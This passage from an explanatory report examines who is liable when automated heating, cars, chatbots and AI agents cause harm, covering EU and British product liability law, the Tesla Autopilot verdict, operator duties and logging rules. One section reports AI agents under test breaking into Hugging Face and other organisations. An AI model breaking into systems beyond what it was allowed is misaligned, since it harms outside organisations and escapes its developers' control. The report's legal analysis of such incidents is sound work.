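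Thermostats already installed by then remain under the older rule. The Directive's articles do not settle which rule applies if the maker sends a harmful update in 2027 to a thermostat from 2025. The tenant's lawyer could argue that the update is software and therefore a new product, while the maker's lawyer could argue that it is only part of an old one.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and people will bring their claims under those national laws. A state may not make its rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive's unless the Directive allows it.

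### A faulty update, and one that the landlord blocked

Suppose the landlord installs the system in 2027. One night in January 2028 the maker sends a faulty update, and the valves in four flats stay closed after the next peak-hour cut. The woman in one of the flats gets hypothermia.

The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the thermostats worked for a year, because the defect lies in software within its control. Under Article 15, a clause in the lease or the app that excludes liability for updates has no effect against an injured person. If the energy company's command contributed to the harm, the maker still owes the woman full compensation, but can try to recover some of it from the company afterwards. A court may reduce the amount only for her own fault, for instance if she ignored a clear warning and hung a coat over the sensor. Other law determines what the energy company and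 the landlord owe her.

Now suppose the maker finds the mistake and sends a correction on 10 January. The landlord can delay updates for two weeks, and does so because the last one led to complaints. On 15 January a flat goes cold.

If the mistake was in software the maker had supplied, the maker is still liable despite the landlord's delay. The product was already defective, and under Article 13 a third party's act or omission does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. The maker may have a good claim against the landlord for part of the compensation, especially if it told him why the correction was urgent.

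The maker's position is better if its software was safe when supplied and became unsafe later, for example because criminals found a new way to break in. The only fault then is that the system lacks a security update, which the maker did supply. The Directive's preamble gives an owner's failure to install a safety update as an example of something beyond the maker's control. The maker could then argue that the defect arose after the sale.

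But the maker also designed the button that let the landlord wait. If the button gave him the same two-week delay for an urgent safety correction as for a new screen layout, without explanation, the tenant could argue that this design was itself a defect. A specification should require the system to separate safety corrections from other updates, tell the landlord what may happen if he delays a safety correction, and hold the heating at a safe fixed temperature until he installs it.

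### The British proposals

The new Directive does not apply in Great Britain, although Northern Ireland has to implement it, as Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing much of the British rule. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late that year, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. The government will then decide whether to propose legislation. In the meantime, the 1987 Act governs a tenant's claim.

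The Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, whether people download them or buy them inside a device. The Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that the Commission would also stop makers from arguing that a defect arose later if they made or authorised certain modifications or failed to supply updates. This is close to the EU rule.

Unlike the EU, the Commission would exclude connected digital services, such as the cloud service behind a smart device, reasoning that an injured person can sue the device's producer. But suing the producer helps only if it can pay. If the heating system's maker went bankrupt, a British tenant could not sue the cloud supplier under the proposed rules, even if a defect in the cloud service had caused the harm.

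The Commission also wants to make the test for a defect more concrete. It lists seven principles, any one of which would be enough to show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. One covers risks that the maker could reasonably have removed or greatly reduced without spoiling the product's benefits. Another covers avoidable risks for which the maker gave inadequate instructions or warnings.

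The motion sensor would probably fail on both counts, because the maker could have set a minimum temperature and warned tenants that the sensor misses people who sit still. Mondaq doubts that the principles can work alongside the present test, which requires a court to weigh all the circumstances, because a claimant who needs only one principle has an easier task. That would help the tenant, and a maker could at least check its design against the list before selling the product.

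### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In the United States, product liability depends mostly on state law. States can differ even on what counts as a product, and Duffourc mentions a gambling app that was a product in one state but not in another. The country has no general equivalent of the Directive's rule on updates, and the best-known recent verdict on an automated car was not about updates.

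On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, leaving about two-thirds of the responsibility with the driver. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla was to pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

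News reports give the verdict as either $243 million or $329 million. The larger figure, which appears in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, includes compensation for the driver's share of the fault. Without punitive damages, the larger figure falls to $129 million, and Tesla owes the two victims' side 33 percent of that, or $42.6 million, in compensation.

If a European court applying the Directive found the car defective, the driver would be a third party, and his fault would not reduce what the maker owed to people at the roadside. The maker would owe the whole $129 million and could then try to recover some of it from him, so European victims depend less on whether a careless driver can pay. The Directive provides only for compensation and would give no basis for the $200 million in punitive damages. An American maker can therefore face a far larger total, even when the jury blames it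 for only a third of the accident.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

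Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share. The appeal was still undecided in November 2026.

### Whether liability discourages updates

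If makers must pay for harm caused by their updates, they may release fewer updates. This worry is reasonable, because any update can introduce a new mistake and leaving the software alone avoids that risk. But a product that isn't updated may still become more dangerous as criminals find weaknesses or connected services change.

Suppose the energy company plans to change how it sends commands, and the change will cause some thermostats that now work well to miss the end of a cut. If the maker does nothing, the expected harm over the winter is €2 million. A correction costs €200,000 to write and test, and has a 1 percent chance of causing €10 million of harm, which adds an expected €100,000. The maker's own costs depend on which of these harms it has to pay for.

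| What the maker has to pay for | Cost of sending the correction | Cost of sending nothing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither faulty nor missing updates | €200,000 | €0 | Send nothing |
| Faulty updates only | €300,000 | €0 | Send nothing |
| Faulty updates and missing safety updates | €300,000 | €2,000,000 | Send the correction |

The objection holds for a law that covers only faulty updates, but the Directive also covers a failure to provide necessary safety updates, so a maker cannot avoid liability by doing nothing. Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better version or an update came out later, so releasing an improvement does not amount to admitting that the earlier version was defective.

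The objection has more force for updates unrelated to safety. Suppose a new feature carries the same expected harm of €100,000 and would earn the maker €50,000. The maker will drop it, and should if those are the only costs and benefits. But if the feature would also save tenants €300,000 in energy, they lose those savings because the maker bears the risk and receives little of the benefit. The maker could offer the feature as a paid option or try it in a few buildings first.

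A maker might also try to avoid liability by selling products it cannot update. It would then give up control at the sale and could again argue that a defect arose later. Courts would still judge whether such a product was safe enough when sold, and a connected thermostat that nobody can repair may well not be. From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of most connected products to deal with security weaknesses for a support period, normally at least five years.

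Groups on both sides of the Tesla appeal make broader claims about innovation. An association of lawyers who represent injured people argues that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Both groups have an obvious interest in the outcome. The EU rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on updates.

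The effect will also depend on how many injured people claim. If only one in ten does, the expected cost of sending nothing falls from €2 million to €200,000. Writing, testing and sending the correction would still cost €210,000, so the maker saves €10,000 by leaving the thermostats as they are, even though the law would make it pay for every injury traced to them.

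## What operators and deployers owe for systems they run

The landlord ran the heating on the January evening, and the energy company turned it down. Neither is liable under product law just for using a defective system, so the woman in the chair needs another legal basis for a claim against them. That basis usually involves control. Branches of law test for control differently, so the party that controls a valve under one branch can differ from the party that controls it under another.

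### Legal tests of control

#### The right to direct somebody's work

If an employee carelessly hurts someone while doing their job, the employer normally has to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law that US courts often follow, defines an employee as an agent whose principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. An employer therefore can't avoid liability just by never giving orders. The usual reasons for the rule are that the employer profits from the work, can make it safer through training and supervision, and is more likely than the employee to be able to pay.

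More than one company can have the right to control the same act. In Viasystems v Thermal Transfer, an English case of 2005, a fitter's mate crawled through some ducting in a factory and damaged the sprinkler system, which flooded the building. One company employed him and had supplied him to another, and each had somebody on site who could have told him to stop. The Court of Appeal asked who was entitled to control his negligent act so as to prevent it. It decided that both companies were and that they had to share the cost equally.

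The rule is harder to apply to machines. If the landlord employed a caretaker who turned off the radiators because he carelessly assumed that a flat was empty, the landlord would be liable. The learning program makes the same mistake, but the law does not regard a program as careless, so nobody has committed a wrong for which the landlord could be liable. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed to close this gap. An organisation that uses a machine as it would use a human helper would be liable for the machine on the same terms as for the helper. A court would judge the machine by the standard for a human helper until machines do the job better than people, and after that by the standard of comparable machines that the organisation could have used.

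#### Deciding why and how to process data

EU data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that "alone or jointly with others determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the definition is broad to protect people effectively and completely.

Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. Visitors' data went to Facebook as soon as they opened the page, whether or not they clicked the button or had a Facebook account. Fashion ID never saw the data and could not influence what Facebook did with them. Subject to the German court's findings of fact, the court still considered Fashion ID a joint controller of the data's collection and transmission, because Facebook would not have received the data without the button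 and Fashion ID had added the button to get more publicity for its clothes.

The court also held that a party is a controller only for the stages whose purposes and means it helps to decide, so Fashion ID was not a controller of whatever Facebook did with the data afterwards. Joint controllers may also bear unequal responsibility, because they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees. According to the court's press release, *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019), Fashion ID had to tell visitors, at the time of collection, who it was and why the data was being collected.

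The landlord is in a similar position. By installing the motion sensors, he lets the maker collect readings about his tenants, and he gets lower energy bills in return. He is probably a joint controller for collecting the readings and sending them to the maker, even if he never looks at them. He is probably not a joint controller when the maker later uses them to improve its program for other buildings. His settings also matter, because a German state's guidance, which JD Supra's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines* summarises, treats the user of a platform as a controller if the settings give that user a decisive influence on the processing.

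In Fashion ID, the court thought the website's responsibility appeared even greater towards visitors without a Facebook account. This suggests that the landlord should take particular care over guests, who have no dealings with the maker.

Dividing a process into stages works well for deciding who must inform people or obtain their consent, but less well for physical harm that several stages cause together. The presence detection, the peak-hour cut and the cloud outage each had a different controller in the ordinary sense, and none of them alone would have left the flat cold all night. The court avoided this problem by stating that its limit does not affect any liability under national law.

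#### Control over the risk

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed making the "operator" of an autonomous machine strictly liable. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of operating the technology and benefits from its operation. This is broader than the usual meaning, because it can include a company that never commands an individual machine.

In the group's example, the "front-end operator" of a self-driving car is the owner, who decides when and where it goes. The "back-end operator" is the company that supplies its maps, navigation and software updates. As cars become more autonomous, the company's decisions have more effect on whether the car hits anyone, and the owner's have less. The group would therefore put strict liability on whichever of the two has more control over the risk. An operator must also benefit from the car's operation, but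 the group did not want to choose between the two on that basis because benefits are often hard to quantify.

The European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a draft law that would make all the operators of a system liable to the victim for the whole amount. The operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The draft, in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), defines control as any action that influences how a system operates and so how far it exposes other people to risk.

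Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a passer-by and causes €100,000 of harm. The shop that sent it out had 30 percent of the control, and the company that runs its software had 70 percent. Under the expert group's proposal, only the software company is strictly liable. If that company is bankrupt and uninsured, the passer-by has to prove that the shop was at fault to get compensation from it. Under Parliament's draft, she can claim the full €100,000 from the shop. The shop can then try to recover €70,000 from the software company, but bears the loss if it can't. Parliament's version is better for the victim, but it can make a small shop pay mostly for the software company's decisions.

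No court has applied either version, because neither became law. Both reserve strict liability for the more dangerous systems. The expert group mainly meant vehicles, drones and robots in public spaces, and thought that smart home appliances would typically not qualify. Operators of such appliances would be liable if they failed to choose, monitor or maintain them with proper care. Under Parliament's draft, the landlord would have to prove that he had done all this and had regularly installed the available updates. He would have trouble proving it if he had put off a safety correction for two weeks because tenants complained about the last update.

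Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the division between high-risk and low-risk uses as a possible source of legal uncertainty. The heating system, for example, is hard to classify because it looks low-risk in a mild October but can kill a frail tenant in January.

| Test | Landlord | Energy company |
|---|---|---|
| Right to direct the work | Yes for a caretaker, unclear for a program | Yes for its dispatcher |
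| Deciding why and how to process data | Probably, for collecting the readings and sending them to the maker | Probably not, if it sees only the building's total power use |
| Control over the risk, with a benefit | Yes. He chose the system, sets its limits and saves energy | Yes during a cut, which lowers the heat and reduces demand |

### Moving duties from the driver to an organisation

A human driver decides where to go, steers the car and can stop it. When software drives, somebody else must take on her legal duties, and recent laws assign many of them to organisations.

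Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the company that made the car or its software, which must make sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A person sitting where she could take control is a "user-in-charge". She cannot normally be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but she must take over when it properly asks her to, and she remains responsible for things like insurance. If nobody on board has that role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Under an earlier Act, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

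The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, even if Britain's law had applied there. The immunity covers vehicles that the authorities have approved as self-driving, and Uber was still testing its car.

Since July 2021, German law has allowed driverless cars in approved areas, provided that a "technical supervisor" is available. This person can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch it continuously, but if the car puts itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take steps to secure the traffic around it. The vehicle's keeper, often a company, must ensure that somebody carries out these duties, and is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes.

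In the United States, the ordinary rule for small drones requires a remote pilot to keep the drone in sight and makes the pilot directly responsible for the flight. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed separate rules, known as Part 108, for drones flown out of sight. The company operating the drones would need a permit or certificate and would be responsible for its flights. It would appoint flight coordinators who could intervene in flights and an operations supervisor to oversee safety, none of whom would need a pilot's licence.

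| Law | Organisation's duty | What an individual still has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Keep the car safe and legal; respond to problems on journeys with no user-in-charge | Take over when the car asks | Passed in May 2024; the government is aiming for the second half of 2027 for the full scheme |
| German road traffic law | Maintain the car and provide a technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres, switch the car off and contact passengers | In force since July 2021 |
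| US Part 108 for drones | Hold a permit or certificate and answer for the flights | Oversee the flights and intervene where possible | Proposed in August 2025; an operator should check for a final version and any changes |

These laws mostly avoid arguments about who had more control, because an organisation has to accept the role before the vehicle moves. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended this approach, and suggested that the provider who enters a self-driving car in a national register should be liable for it. Nobody has to register a heating system like this, but the landlord and the energy company could still name, in every lease, one company that must deal with a tenant's claim first and settle each party's share of the liability afterwards.

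The German model has a weakness that the British one partly shares. If a company gives a technical supervisor more cars than she can handle, she may become a moral crumple zone, just as a driver might have been. A regulator therefore has to check staffing as well as who is named as responsible.

### Deployers under the AI Act and Italian law

While Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, Article 26 sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. In summary, they must:

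- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as they control those data;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and report the problem;
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control;
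- tell workers, and in many cases other people whom its decisions affect, that they are using it.

The second duty covers the overseer's authority as well as her skill, so a landlord who tells a caretaker to "watch the heating" without letting him turn off the learning program would not satisfy it. However, Article 26, like Article 14, probably doesn't cover the heating in the block of flats.

Article 26 will apply from the same dates as Article 14, in December 2027 or August 2028. Authorities can fine a deployer that violates it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The fines do not go to the people the system has hurt, and the article does not provide them any other compensation.

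Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026, which came into force on 30 September 2026, added criminal penalties and help for injured people, according to Mondaq. A professional deployer of a high-risk system commits a crime if it intentionally fails to put the legally required human oversight in place and so endangers life or safety. Makers that leave out safeguards can be guilty through intent or gross negligence, but deployers must have acted intentionally. A deployer would therefore probably escape prosecution if bad planning left its overseer overworked, but might not if it removed the overseer to save money.

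The court can also fine the deployer's company 600 to 1,000 "quotas" of €258 to €1,549 each, or roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million in total. It can also suspend the company's licences or stop it from contracting with public authorities. However, until the AI Act's oversight duties apply, there may be few deployers with a legal duty of oversight to breach.

The decree's civil rules cover harm from any AI system. They reduce what an injured person has to prove, without making deployers strictly liable. If someone breaches a duty under the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. A certificate that the system complies with the Act does not by itself exclude liability. An injured person can also ask the party she considers responsible to identify its liability insurer within 30 days, and then claim directly from the insurer.

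In Italy, the woman in the chair could use the insurance rules against her landlord if the learning program counts as an AI system. The presumption would help her much less, because Article 26 probably placed no duty on him that he could have breached.

### Who answers for AI agents

A company may be tempted to treat an AI system that serves its customers as a separate party, responsible for its own actions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after the journey, and the airline refused to refund him.

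In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

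The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) is only a modest precedent. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024) sees it as a small step beyond earlier law on automated tools programmed in advance.

The ruling also left companies two possible defences. First, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might not be liable for a rare mistake. Vicarious liability would be stricter, because an airline must pay for an employee's careless advice even if it trained him well. Second, Air Canada claimed that its contract protected it but never produced the relevant terms. A company that did produce such terms might avoid liability.

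#### Contracts that leave losses with the customer

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. The EU's new product liability rules would not help those customers, because the rules don't cover purely financial loss.

Suppose a tenant lets a software agent use her bank login to pay her €900 rent, and it pays ten times. The landlord may return the extra €8,100. If the money went to a fraudster instead, the bank can cite its warning and the agent's seller can cite its terms of service. In the EU, a court may refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer, but the tenant would still have to show why the seller should pay.

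The bank has a reasonable argument against liability, since it can't tell whether the customer or her agent gave the order, and she chose to share her login. But she can't inspect the agent before using it, while the agent's seller can test it and fix its mistakes. Losses would be easier to prevent if the bank offered agents a separate login with a limit, perhaps one payment a month of up to €900 to her landlord's account. The bank would then know which orders came from the agent, and could fairly be held liable for letting it exceed the limit.

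Parliament's 2020 draft would have voided any agreement that reduced the rights it gave an injured person against an operator, but those rights covered only certain kinds of loss.

#### Agents that broke into other organisations

In the summer of 2026, some AI agents harmed outsiders who had no contract to rely on. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its agents as the probable source until 20 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI published its account in August and paused some of its training.

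On 30 July its competitor Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the European Commission is looking into the reported incidents at both companies.

Both companies acknowledged that the agents were theirs, which Air Canada did not do for its chatbot. Acknowledging this did not mean accepting liability, but it settled whose agents they were, which is often disputed. OpenAI made the agents, chose the test and ran it, so it was maker, deployer and operator at once, and no outside user had given the agents a task.

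The test of control over the risk points clearly to OpenAI, because it decided what the agents could do and where they ran, and the exercise was for its own benefit. The employment test is less clear, because the agents did something OpenAI had not asked for. But an employer can be liable even for deliberate wrongs if they are closely enough connected with the employee's job. If a security firm told its trainees to practise on a model building and they broke into the real one next door, a court might well find a close connection, because the firm taught them to break in and failed to keep them inside the model.

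The EU's product liability rules would not give Hugging Face a claim, because companies cannot use them and they do not cover a model that its developer is still testing. A company in Hugging Face's position has to rely on other law, such as negligence, and prove that the developer did not contain its agents carefully enough, even though the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

### The dispute in the European Parliament

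These incidents revived an argument over AI liability that the Commission had tried to end. It proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over the issue in a debate on 22 October 2026.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's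 vice-president for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents.

But the centre-right is divided. Axel Voss, a German member of the same group as Kokalari, wrote Parliament's 2020 report on AI liability, according to WiredGov's *AI rules*. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, says Voss is one of the members who now see gaps in the law. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

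Kokalari and Virkkunen have a good argument about prevention, because a new law would not help much if authorities are not yet enforcing the old one. But the AI Act mainly sets safety duties backed by fines, and someone whose business an agent has damaged needs compensation. People who think the Act is strict enough could still want a better way for victims to claim.

Restoring the withdrawn directive would also achieve less than the comparison with chargers suggests. A charger's manufacturer is liable without fault, whereas victims would still have had to establish fault under the directive. It would have given them access to evidence and a presumption about causes, much as Italy now does. Covering testing, as Van Sparrentak wants, would address the gap that Hugging Face's case exposed, but the old directive would have addressed only part of it.

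### Whether organisations will give up control

If control brings responsibility, an organisation can save money by controlling less, or by claiming to control nothing. American courts created this incentive for online services in the 1990s. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamation in a forum whose content it did not review. In 1995 another court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it screened messages to keep its boards suitable for families. These rulings left a service that tried to remove harmful messages worse off than one that ignored them. In 1996 Congress passed a law that largely protected both kinds of service.

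The energy company could face the same incentive. Suppose it can spend €20,000 a winter to monitor how cold the flats get, without learning whose they are, and end dangerous cuts early. This would reduce serious injuries from four to one, and each injury costs €50,000 in compensation. If the company is liable only when it monitors the flats, monitoring costs it €70,000 and not monitoring costs nothing. If it is liable either way, not monitoring costs €200,000, so it will monitor them.

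#### Counting the power to control

One reply is to judge an organisation's control by what it could have done, even if it did nothing. The employment test already works this way, because a right to give orders is enough. The EU's product rules also take this approach, treating a maker that can send updates as still in control even if it sends none.

A party also cannot give up control just by saying in a contract that it has none. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* explains that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) thinks contract terms do not always decide who is a controller, because otherwise companies could "contract out" of the role. Waymo says its remote assistants advise its cars rather than control them, since the software can reject the advice. That distinction may matter to an assistant who gives bad advice, but it should not matter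 much to an injured pedestrian, because Waymo runs both the assistants and the software.

This reply deals well with organisations that pretend to have no control, but not with those that really give it up. A company can design a heating system that nobody can override, or sell one that nobody can update. The test should also count a power only if the organisation could reasonably have used it to prevent the harm. The cloud supplier could turn off the servers for every building in the country, but it knows nothing about the flats, and turning off the servers would not warm them.

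#### A duty to keep control

The law can also forbid organisations from giving up certain powers. A German company may not send out a driverless car without a supervisor who can switch it off, and Italy can punish a deployer that deliberately omits required oversight. Such duties have the advantage of applying before anyone gets hurt.

Under Article 26, though, deployers must keep logs and check input data only to the extent that they control them. This creates a loophole, because a deployer that leaves all the logs with the provider has no duty to keep them, although the provider may have one. Lawmakers could close the loophole by requiring deployers to obtain access to the logs before they start using the system.

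A duty to keep control can also preserve the wrong kind of control. If the law had required a dispatcher at the energy company to approve every restoration of heat, the outage at eight would have blocked her approval. A better rule would require the company to make sure the heat returns on time, and let the company choose whether a person or a timer in the thermostat turns it back on.

#### Attaching liability to benefit

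An organisation that gives up control usually wants to keep its profits. If liability follows the benefit, the energy company cannot escape liability by ignoring cold flats, because it still profits from every cut. Benefit played a part in Fashion ID's case, where the retailer wanted publicity, and it is part of the expert group's definition of an operator.

The expert group objects that benefits are hard to measure. The landlord saves on fuel, the energy company avoids buying expensive power, the maker collects data, and even the tenant may pay a lower rent. No formula can fairly convert these benefits into shares of a hospital bill. Benefiting from the system also doesn't show that a party could have prevented the harm, so liability based on benefit alone might raise prices without making the system safer.

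But even if a court cannot use benefit to divide the final cost, it can use it to determine who has to pay the injured woman. It could hold every organisation that profits from running the system liable to her for the whole amount, and then divide the cost according to what each could have done. This would be close to Parliament's 2020 draft, except that an organisation could not escape this liability by giving up its control. The tenants should not share this liability, because they did not choose the system and do not run it as a business.

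Giving up control can make a system safer, though the objection also assumes it is always bad. If the energy company lets tenants override its heating cuts, it has less control but the flats are safer, so it deserves less of the blame when a tenant who understands the override chooses not to use it. The company would be evading responsibility if it gave the override to a tenant who couldn't reach the dial. Before accepting such a change, the landlord should ask who will be able to restore the heat, and test whether that person can do it on a cold night.

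## Finding out after an accident who was in control

Moral and legal tests of responsibility depend on what people knew and could do at particular moments, so after an accident someone has to reconstruct those moments from records. The injured tenant usually has none of these records, and the maker, the landlord and the energy company each have only some.

### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What an investigator can't establish without it |
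|---|---|
| Every command, with its source, start and end | Whether the energy company, the landlord, the tenant or the learning program closed a valve |
| Software version on each device | Whether last night's update changed the behaviour, and which other homes have the same fault |
| What each person's screen or phone displayed | Whether somebody who did nothing had any warning |
| Requests and answers, down to the valve | Whether the system refused a request, lost it or carried it out |
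| Hand-overs | Who had charge at each moment, if two parties each thought the other did |
| State of the network | Whether a message got lost or nobody sent it |
| One clock for all devices | Which event came first, and so which could have caused the other |

A record that gives the wrong source for an action can be worse than no record. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. In 2019 the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change a branch's accounts remotely without the branch's knowledge. Some of these changes looked as if the person running the branch had made them. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had no access to the records that could have provided that evidence.

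The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators had thousands of recorded events, but many of the recorders' clocks disagreed, so they first had to put the events in order. The official inquiry recommended recorders with synchronised time. One power company's alarm software had also failed that afternoon without its operators realising, so even a perfect record of the grid would have given a false impression of what those operators knew.

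The maker should not hold the only copy of the heating records. A thermostat can add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, and send the latest code to the landlord every night. He can't read the records from the code, but if somebody later alters an old entry, the codes will no longer match the one he has.

### What the law requires systems to record

Cars have the most exact rules. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's help. It requires these cars to carry a recorder that logs when the system turns on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre, along with the time and software version. An investigator can use this log to establish whether the car or the driver was in control.

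German law requires more of driverless cars. After an accident or an intervention by the technical supervisor, for example, the car's keeper must have a record of the software version, the delay and capacity of the network, and any commands sent from outside. This covers much of the table above, but not what was on the supervisor's screen.

The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Its *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), by FireTail, a company that sells security software, interprets this to mean that a human reviewer's notes or manually exported logs are not enough.

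Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of the logs, which include finding situations where the system may become dangerous and monitoring it after its sale, but not establishing who was in control. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, logs for these systems must include the period of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

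Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period for providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six months may be too short, because an injured person has three years to begin a product liability claim. Germany has a better rule for cars that share the driving with a person. Data on hand-overs of control must normally be deleted after six months, but after an accident the limit is three years.

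### Identifying AI agents and the people they act for

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard published in 2020, can keep a program's actions separate from those of the user it acts for. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the program looks identical to the user, from delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity while acting on the user's behalf.

Tobin South and colleagues applied this idea to AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed one credential for the user, another for the agent, and a third that links the two and states what the user has allowed the agent to do. The landlord's portal could then record that a particular agent acted for the tenant in flat 12, with permission to choose a temperature between 18 and 22 degrees until Friday. If that agent passed the job to a second agent, the record would need to include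 both. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a possible project to test existing identity standards on AI agents.

Such credentials can prove what a user permitted, but not whether she understood it. They also work only if agents present them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to be there, and OpenAI did not at first know that they were its own. For cases like that, the developer has to keep records of which agents it is running and what they connect to.

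### When one party holds the evidence

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can require the maker to present this evidence in an easily understood form, and can protect trade secrets. The maker can also ask for evidence she holds, if it shows that it needs this for its defence.

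Article 10 lets her rely on presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

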